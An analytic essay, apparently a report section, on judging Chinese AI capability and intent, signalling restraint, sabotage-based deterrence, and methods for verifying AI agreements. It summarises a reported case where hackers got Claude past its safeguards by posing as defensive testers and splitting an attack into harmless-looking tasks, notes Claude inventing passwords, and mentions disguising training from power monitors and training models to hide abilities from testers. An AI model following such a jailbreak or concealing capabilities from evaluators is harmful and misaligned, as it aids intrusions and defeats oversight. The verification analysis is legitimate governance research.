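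Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to Congress, and her wording varied. The written statement from ODNI (2026) repeated the sentence almost unchanged. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told the Senate committee on 18 March that China was the most capable competitor, but she left out the 2030 aim, probably to save time. The next day, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, she restored the aim for the House committee and put "The IC assesses" in front of it. Those words mark the aim as a judgement but don't show how sure the agencies were.

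The same agencies separated ambition from capability much more carefully when assessing Taiwan. They judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Separately, they judged that the Chinese armed forces were "probably" making steady but uneven progress on the capabilities an invasion would need. They made the same distinction for Iranian missiles, writing that before the 2026 war Iran had space rockets it could use to develop a long-range missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so".

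An equally careful judgement on AI, invented here as an example, might read: "China could probably train a model equal to the best American one by 2030 if it obtained enough advanced chips. Our confidence is low because we cannot see its unreleased models." A reader could act on this judgement and check in 2030 whether it was right.

The National Interest (2026) praised the agencies' analysis of cyber threats but complained that they hedged about specific ongoing operations. Such hedging can be justified, because naming an operation may reveal how the agencies found it.

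It is harder to interpret an assessment that barely mentions a subject. In 2024, senior officials warned Congress about AI in election interference and propaganda. Defense One found no meaningful mention of either in the 2026 assessment or at the Senate hearing, and noted that the Trump administration had been dismantling programmes against disinformation. The lack of discussion does not by itself show that the threat has shrunk.

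### Britain's forecasts to 2027

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The paper estimated what AI would let attackers of different skill levels do, and attached a probability term to most of its judgements. It named no rival state and described no state's aims.

The terms come from a scale set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office responsible for British analytic standards. According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, while American analysts use it for 20% to 45%. A "realistic possibility" is 40% to just under 50%, which is higher than many readers would guess.

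| Statement | Kind | Likelihood given | Support given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: China is the most capable competitor in AI | Present ability | None | None |
| US: China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | Aim | None | None |
| US: China is driving the adoption of AI at scale | Present activity | None | Mentions talent, data, funding and partnerships, without figures |
| US: AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts | Past use | None, stated as fact | No conflict named |
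| UK: Attackers already use AI to improve existing methods | Present use | Almost certain | Lists the tasks, but no cases |
| UK: Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 | Forecast | Realistic possibility | Depends on defences lagging or staying the same |
| UK: Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 | Forecast | Unlikely | Skilled people will still have to take part |
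| UK: Technical surprise | Forecast | Likely | AI and its use in hacking are changing fast |

Some of the British forecasts are less informative than their precise terms suggest. NCSC was almost certain that AI would continue to make "elements" of hacking more effective, but that would be true even if AI only helped criminals write better emails. In January 2024, NCSC had been almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Attacks could rise for many reasons, so even a large increase would not show that AI caused it.

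The forecast about fully automated attacks is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. Even if such attacks appeared in 2027, that would not prove the analysts had judged badly, since about three in ten events they call "unlikely" should happen. Since the forecast, however, British and American tests in July 2026 have provided new evidence. The two most reliable American models completed an entire simulated network attack, one in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven. The network had no defenders, so this was not an advanced attack in NCSC's sense, but it is still a good reason to put the chance well above 25% to 35% now.

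British analysts are also supposed to separate judgements based on information from those that rest only on assumptions, under a standard set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The National Cyber Security Centre did this with its forecast about critical systems, whose stated probability no longer applies if defences improve quickly.

The NCSC published no confidence ratings. PHIA bases these on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. AI's changeability would lower a rating, however good the sources were. Without a rating, a minister can't tell whether "unlikely" is based on years of observing hackers or on an educated guess about next year's models.

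### Signals that cost something

A state's aims are easier to believe if it pays a price for declaring them. Fearon's model of bluffing explains why a free announcement is worth little. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies this idea to AI and describes four kinds of *costly signal*, which differ in when the sender pays:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
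| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does next | A large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | Investment in models whose reasoning people can inspect |

These signals may work badly for the most alarming kind of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to build AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. A rival that feared this might attack first, so Washington would want to convince rivals that it would not abuse such power, whether or not that was true.

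Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a restrained state. An aggressive state gains the same 10, plus 50 from dominating its rivals later. If a testing facility costs 8, both states will build it, and a rival can't tell them apart. If it costs 20, only the aggressive state will build it. There is no cost at which only the restrained state would build the facility, so building it can't serve as a signal of restraint.

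A penalty that applies only if the state attacks works better. If the penalty is 55, the restrained state can agree to it and expect never to incur it. The aggressive state would lose 5 by attacking, so it has no reason to. The rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. But a state that dominated the world might refuse to accept the penalty, and its own voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an enemy. Patell and Guest therefore see some promise in having the state hand over assets in advance, which it would get back only if it kept its word. The assets would have to be worth more to the state than domination, which is a hard condition to meet.

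Even an honest signal of peaceful intentions goes out of date as governments change and leaders change their minds, perhaps because new power tempts them. If a peaceful government had a 10% chance of turning hostile each year, its chance of staying peaceful for five years would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A rival that was certain of the government's current intentions would still have good reason to worry.

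Companies develop most frontier models, and foreign governments may mistake a company's ambitions for those of its government. Chinese military researchers did this with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A US chief executive who promises investors superintelligence may therefore send Chinese officials a signal that the US government did not intend.

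### Leaders and analysts watch different things

A costly signal also has to reach somebody who pays attention to it. Yarhi-Milo's archival research found that leaders relied on vivid impressions and intelligence services on weapons. She tested her view that different observers select different evidence against two standard theories, which hold that observers infer a rival's intentions from its costly behaviour or from its military strength. Her Soviet cases covered the Carter administration as détente collapsed and the Reagan administration at the end of the Cold War. The abstract of *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports strong support for her view and only mixed support for the other two.

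Yarhi-Milo argues in *Knowing the Adversary* that leaders start from their existing beliefs, theories and personal impressions. Meeting Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's mind about Soviet intentions, while American intelligence agencies continued to concentrate on Soviet forces. Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, reports Yarhi-Milo's view that leaders often disregard their own experts' evaluations after meeting the other side in person.

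States that send signals about AI face a serious problem, because foreign leaders and analysts may give more weight to other evidence. If China opened a data centre to foreign auditors, an American president might be more impressed by a warm conversation with Xi Jinping, and American analysts by the number of new chips in the building, so even a sincere signal that required a real sacrifice could change few minds.

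Leaders are sometimes right to trust their impressions of other leaders. Gorbachev was different from his predecessors, and an analyst who counted missiles would have been slow to notice. But an impression of Xi is not evidence of what Chinese software can do. An adviser could ask a leader and an intelligence service to write down their beliefs about intent and capability separately, with evidence for each, before discussing them.

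### Hacking with a company's model

The best evidence of capability is use, and AI companies now publish some of the most detailed accounts of how their models are used. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used its Claude model in September to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company carrying out defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

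Claude then searched the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from searching a network to breaking into it. The group succeeded against a small number of its targets.

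Security researchers raised doubts, partly because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses and code samples, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers, or explain publicly how it had linked them to China. Some also thought the novelty was overstated, because the attackers relied mainly on common hacking tools. Anthropic had to correct its claim about the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

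The share of the work that is automated is also an unreliable measure of autonomy. If people carry out only five of a campaign's 1,000 steps, it is 99.5% automated, but it could not have happened without people if those five steps include choosing the target and deciding what to steal. The case is therefore compatible with the NCSC's view that skilled people would have to remain involved.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. Its report embarrassed the company by showing that criminals and spies could get around its safeguards, but also advertised a powerful model and supported its calls for regulation. Anthropic's main claim, that somebody used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign, deserves considerable trust because the company could see the requests. The link to the Chinese state is less certain for outsiders, who have only Anthropic's word for it.

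If the attribution is right, the campaign shows both intent and capability, but it reveals almost nothing about Chinese models because it used American AI.

An earlier case shows how such evidence can change as people repeat it. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. Gabbard later told Congress about an August 2025 extortion operation against the same kinds of victim, attributing it only to "cyber actors". Defense One then called it "China-run". A reader who saw only that article would have counted a criminal's attack as evidence about a state. Gabbard did not mention the November report in either opening statement, though it was more relevant to threats from China. The agencies may have doubted it or had other reasons to leave it out.

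In February 2026, Google reported that APT31, a hacking group that Western governments link to Chinese intelligence, had used its Gemini model to analyse weaknesses and plan tests against American targets. This is evidence of intent and interest in AI, but planning an attack falls short of carrying one out. The same month, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who had used commercial AI to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker exploited weak passwords and gave up on better-defended networks. Amazon thought the motive was money and found no link to a state. The case supports the NCSC's expectation that AI would mostly help people use known methods on a larger scale.

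These reports also miss groups that run open-weight models on their own computers, because companies can monitor only the users of their own services and nobody can monitor these groups. This gap is likely to grow. In July 2026, Kimi K3 already completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If state hackers switch to open-weight models, companies could report less misuse even as it increases.

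### Should a state plan against capability or intent?

Military planners often argue that a state should prepare for what its rivals can do, because rivals' intentions can change suddenly. Patell and Guest's account of changing governments supports this argument. Preparations also take time, so a country that waits for proof of hostility may have no defence when it is attacked. An unnecessary defence wastes only money, but a country that wrongly trusts a rival could lose its independence.

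Their critics reply that in practice everybody considers intent, as Singer's formula does. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States, but no American planner treats it as a threat. The critics add that preparing for the worst often does harm beyond the money spent, and can create the hostility planners fear. The American agencies recognised this in March 2026, when they wrote that stronger US satellite networks would pose a "security dilemma" to competitors and probably encourage them to pursue new weapons. The agencies also thought some adversaries probably kept chemical and biological weapons programmes partly because they believed the United States and its allies had them.

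Suppose two states each have 100 units of some weapon and want only to match each other. Each knows that the other's total could be 50% above its own estimate, so it builds enough to match that higher figure. Both will have 150 after one round, 225 after two and about 338 after three. If they had matched their best estimates, both would have stayed at 100. Real states have limited budgets and sometimes learn the truth, as Washington did about Soviet missiles in 1961, but the example shows how caution on both sides can drive an arms race that neither wants.

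AI makes it harder to plan against a rival's capabilities, because a software update can change what a weapon does overnight. Planners then have to prepare for everything the rival's chips and drones might do with better software. That threat is much larger and vaguer, so it does more to encourage an arms race.

The critics' approach also has a weakness, because intent is harder to observe than capability, and a government that relies on it may see what it hopes to see. The Iraq case is a warning to both sides, because analysts judged Saddam Hussein's intent fairly well and then inferred weapons that he did not have.

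How much evidence a state needs depends on the response it is considering. Fixing weak passwords and updating old software is cheap and threatens nobody, so a state should do it against any capable attacker, whatever that attacker intends. Putting weapons near a rival's border or attacking its data centres is expensive and provocative, so a state should have much better evidence of both capability and intent before doing either.

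### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy that depends heavily on such evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no major power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating the world. A threatened power would first sabotage the project, by corrupting the training run through a cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing the data centre. Since every power knows this, the paper argues, each should hold back. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

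The strategy is an extreme case of planning against capability, because a state would act on what a rival's AI could do without waiting to learn how the rival meant to use it. For the threat of sabotage to work, the state would have to know that the rival's project existed, how close it was to the dangerous level, and whether sabotage would stop it.

Critics reply that a state would not know when to attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run for a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one for an ordinary model. Nobody has agreed on what level of capability is dangerous or how to measure it. CAISI and DeepSeek differed by six months over how far V4 Pro trailed American models, even though anyone could download the model. Estimates of an unreleased model would be much less accurate. If only three months separated the first clear signs of danger from a decisive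 lead, a six-month error could lead a state to attack far too early or too late.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a rival carries out 200 large training runs over several years, and ten of them would produce a dangerous model. An intelligence service that correctly identified 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would be doing extremely well. It would miss one dangerous run and flag nine, along with 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its acts of sabotage would hit harmless projects.

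Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies and hackers to learn a lot, because AI companies have many employees and imperfect security. They also propose escalating responses that start with mild ones. A state might accept a one-in-three chance of being right if it were only slowing a project by a few weeks. Deterrence can also work under uncertainty, since a developer that doesn't know what will provoke an attack may avoid anything that might. But the developer might equally hide its work or spread it across many sites, and the victim of a mild cyberattack might mistake it for the start of a larger one.

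Very large training runs are the easiest to detect because they need sites that satellites can find. A better algorithm is harder to detect, as is a finished model used for its most dangerous work inside a company that never releases it. A state that could see only the buildings would have to treat a rival's computing power as proof of a dangerous project, and by that standard it might already have reason to attack.

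Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range, while Burdette and colleagues are at the low end. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats the proposal as an example of hype about military AI's effect on deterrence.

Uncertainty could also make an attack less likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can give any country such dominance, that the United States is about to get it, and that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 40%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the previous ones are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. If the rival would attack at anything above 10%, American reassurance would only have to lower the last figure from 60% to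 below 50%. This is much easier than proving that the United States would never abuse its power, but Washington would have to guess both the rival's estimates and its threshold for attacking.

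## Proposals for verifying AI agreements between rival states, 2023 to 2026

No international body has the power to inspect a state's AI chips, models or military software. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on governments to report on themselves and excludes national defence. A state that wants to know what a rival is training therefore depends on its own intelligence services. Since 2023, researchers have been designing agreements under which each side would give the other enough evidence to judge compliance.

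Nuclear inspectors already have such access. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium to bombs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the agency combines accounts of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It also has a defined threshold for concern, treating eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. The agency cannot punish violators. It reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the think tank RAND.

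The OPCW, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspects declared chemical plants. In 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stocks of chemical weapons. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, and American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

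IAEA inspection is a poor model for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Both are recognised nuclear powers, so the IAEA inspects only the sites they offer. American and Soviet inspections of each other's missile bases during the Cold War are a closer precedent.

### A rule to check

If the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be a moderate limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. The four that set a limit would each ban training runs above a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

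The same hardware formula that tested DeepSeek's claim shows what a run of this size requires. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second is roughly an Nvidia H100. If it achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then:

- each chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP
- the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips
- at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts

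A state violating the agreement could train over a year instead of 90 days, using about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek partly did, could halve either figure, so the agreement would also have to specify how to count operations.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the state described its declared runs accurately, whether those runs obey the rules, whether the known data centres are doing anything else, and whether the state has secret data centres. A system that answers any one of these questions badly is a bad system, even if it answers the other three perfectly, because a state that cheats will choose the easiest route.

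### Counting and finding the chips

The simplest proposal is a chip inventory. Each state would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Remote video tours of data centres might replace some visits, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates them as relatively well established.

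New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings housing only 15% of them. They expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 30 undeclared runs in the example.

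Satellites could find some of the missing chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 45-megawatt site should be visible unless its owner disguises it. If the owner splits the run among five 9-megawatt sites, each falls below the 10-megawatt threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

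Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings because developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. Inspectors may therefore have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

### Watching what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the owner is using them. Under *compute accounting*, the owner records every job, and the recorded hours have to add up to the hours the chips worked. The margin for error is small. ChinaTalk's central estimate was that China had chips equivalent to 1.8 million H100s on its own territory at the end of 2025. If inspectors could account for 95% of those chips' working hours, the remaining 5% would be equivalent to the use of 90,000 H100s, enough for nearly three undeclared runs at once.

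An owner could also falsify the records, so inspectors would want their own measurements. One option is a current sensor clamped to a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training by mixing small updates to a model with ordinary use, the software detected only 48% to 88% of cases. After they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the model updates, it detected at least 98%. But they added this rule after seeing the disguise, and a real cheat would try one they hadn't seen.

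Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different, so he did not have to anticipate how training might be disguised. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore need to limit their response to alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

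Inspectors have to record permitted work on the owner's chips to set the alarm threshold, and this step is the system's weak point. After Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the system missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms that would have warned inspectors of the problem.

Installing a sensor on every chip would take a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect training runs with a single power meter for a whole site. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work between pauses and hid the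 run in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

In small training experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If the same held at full scale, a cheat would need 62,000 to 118,000 chips instead of 32,000. The result is encouraging, but nobody has tested the method on a real data centre, where batteries might smooth out the rhythm and other machines might produce a similar one.

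Another option is a *network tap*, a device that records data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The tap would send inspectors only hashes of the traffic, the short strings that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapon records. Inspectors could later pick a hash and have the owner submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 at random would expose at least one false record 96% of the time (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

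The tap would not stop a hidden training run, but it would make the finished model hard for the owner to get out of the building. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Chips would have fast connections within groups of perhaps 128 and very slow connections outside them. Answering a user's question requires sending only a few kilobytes of text, while chips jointly training a model with 100 billion parameters may have to exchange about 200 gigabytes at each step. The owner could therefore sell AI services but not train a large model efficiently, at least until someone found a way to train with much less communication.

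### Repeating part of the computation

When a state declares a training run, a rival may want proof that the description is true. Repeating the whole run would be extremely expensive and would not produce a matching model. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honestly conducted runs that start from different random numbers end with different but equally valid parameters.

Inspectors can repeat short stretches of a training run. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and submits a hash of each saved version, along with the order of the training data. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved version at the start of each, and check that they reach the next saved version, allowing for small rounding differences. If 1% of the intervals were false, checking 300 would reveal at least one about 95% of the time. For a run divided into 10,000 intervals,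 this would take 3% of the original compute.

One practical difficulty is that the inspectors need a data centre that both states trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another is that a developer might skip the training and forge a sequence of saved versions that passes the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

A cheat could hide data or extra work even in the small rounding differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that for finished models these differences usually depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together, rather than on chance. Given those details, Cankaya used only an ordinary processor to predict a small model's results on several types of Nvidia chip down to the last bit. The differences can therefore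 indicate what equipment was used. But an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating AI chips in this way costs about 10,000 times as much as using them, so the method suits only small spot checks. Cankaya's result also applies only to using models, not to training them.

### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious proposals build verification into the chip. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. If a server receives a reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. A more advanced chip could sign a record of every job it runs or block forbidden ones.

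Some current chips already have limited versions of the necessary security features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential model testing. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a determined state, since individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar ones. Fixing a design flaw could mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

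Mistrust is a further obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such functions, but the dispute suggests that Beijing might object to an American chip designed to report its location.

### People who know

A training run on 32,000 chips involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. An agreement could give these people regular private meetings with inspectors, and could protect and reward those who report violations. Inspectors could also interview staff who did not want to report anything and look for contradictions in their accounts.

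If each of 300 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting an illegal run, the chance of at least one report would be about 78%. For a carefully chosen team of 50, that chance would be 22%, and AI systems that do more of the engineering could make such small teams practical. The long wait for a senior defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that even 0.5% may be too high for a closed state.

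National intelligence services can gather evidence without the rival's permission, and Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these services. But a government that receives a tip usually cannot publish its source, so other countries may not believe the accusation.

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They think a complete version of each layer could verify an agreement largely by itself. For the three technical layers, this depends on unfinished research. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they studied need years of development, but that giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

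| Method | What could start soon | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Declarations, factory records and counting by inspectors | Tracing chips already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Visits, cameras and video tours | Finding small or disguised sites |
| Records of chip use | Logs kept by the owner | Meters and network taps that both sides trust |
| Re-running declared work | Small trials | A shared secure data centre; detecting forged records |
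| Security features in chips | Trials with existing features | Chips that resist attack by a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Protected reporting and regular meetings | Evidence that they work in closed states |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Convincing other countries without exposing sources |

### How the checks combine

Three mediocre checks can add up to a fairly good one. Suppose that national intelligence has a 50% chance of detecting an undeclared run, a chip inventory 40% and whistleblowers 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one detects it is 79%.

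The three checks are unlikely to be independent, however. A small military team using smuggled chips at a disguised site might escape all of them. Suppose a quarter of the possible ways to cheat do so, while each check's overall chance of detection stays the same. The checks' chances against the other three-quarters must then be 67%, 53% and 40%. Together they catch 91% of those cases, which is only 68% of the total. In the worst case, the weaker checks find only runs that intelligence would also have found, and the total is 50%. A state that knew which methods escape all three checks would always use them and never be caught.

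Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled an agreement to pause AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret training run can reach the leader's level. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. In the model's main example, both countries benefit from the agreement until month 19. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, this point would come at about month 32. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile.

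Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the reasoning holds for any agreement that freezes AI models and lets the number of chips grow. Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan examines, involves a five-year pause.

### Activity is not capability

All these methods verify activity, so inspectors might establish that a state trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP without learning how capable its AI was. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rivalled leading American models after a run a thirtieth of that size, which DeepSeek would not have had to declare. A state could also improve a model without a large training run, by distilling a rival's model or letting its own reason for longer. Conversely, a state would have to declare a run above the threshold even if it produced a useless model.

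The parties could lower the limit as training became more efficient, but each reduction would make the agreement harder to verify. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years to cover the same ability. A 90-day run of that size would need about 4,000 of the same chips and under 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

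The rule would still have some value. Daley uses a similar rule as the test case in an essay and describes it as a warning system. Each side could go on developing AI but would be less likely to face a surprise. Inspectors would have to test a declared model to learn what it could do, as CAISI does with Chinese models that anyone can download. The owner would have to allow the tests, and a state might train its model to hide some abilities from the testers.

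### Access that reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections that show whether a state is complying also reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. A state may therefore refuse inspections even when it has nothing illegal to hide. They found evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

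An inspector confirming that a data centre complies with an AI agreement might also learn how its owner trains models and where a cyberattack would do the most damage. A rival planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would want this information.

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can learn one fact without learning the rest. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned and which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, without opening either missile. Hashes and secure test centres are meant to do something similar for AI. Baker and colleagues add that the superpowers shared the locations of their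 nuclear bases despite the risk of attack. These arguments work well when the secret is a location, since satellites can already see most large data centres. They are less convincing for records of how a state uses its chips because, as Fujimoto and Benz also point out, AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement.

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that the difficulty of controlling a technology depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into ordinary industry. Missiles in silos are distinctive and have little to do with the civilian economy. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and its owner may have commercial secrets to protect. AI seems closer to the fermenter, since a company can use the same chips and model for advertising or war.

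A rule about large runs avoids part of this problem. It applies whatever the run's purpose, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. A cluster of 32,000 connected chips is also much easier to distinguish from ordinary office computing than a weapons laboratory is from a vaccine plant. But the rule doesn't address integration. If one data centre serves banks, a drug company and an intelligence agency, inspectors looking for an illegal run may learn something about all three. Daley therefore places large computing clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology.

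Daley argues that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement. Software that is better at finding illegal runs also reveals more about other things from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Gargiulo and Kulp provide supporting evidence, noting that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the parameters of AI models.

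Suppose a state values complete certainty about a rival's compliance at 8 (the numbers here are invented). A simple meter that catches half of all violations is then worth 4 and exposes secrets worth 2, so the state accepts it. A better meter that catches 90% is worth 7.2 but exposes secrets worth 8, so the state refuses it. The two countries could still agree on the simple meter, but once the better one exists, opponents of the agreement in each country can call the simple one inadequate, as opponents of a nuclear test ban once did with seismic monitoring. The negotiators then have no meter that both these critics and their security services will accept.

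Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can check exactly what information leaves the building. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. New technology could also make monitors more accurate while revealing less, which would leave more room for agreement. The outcome depends on whether detection or leak prevention improves faster, and the sensor studies of 2026 mostly measured detection, not leaks.

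### The diplomatic position in late 2026

By November 2026 the United States and China had no agreement to declare, limit or inspect training runs. Their governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They provided no way to verify such control, which would be at least as hard for an outsider to check as the software in a drone.

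The mistrust that verification is supposed to overcome has also kept governments from trying it. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. The American accusations about distillation in September 2026 are unlikely to have increased trust between the two governments.

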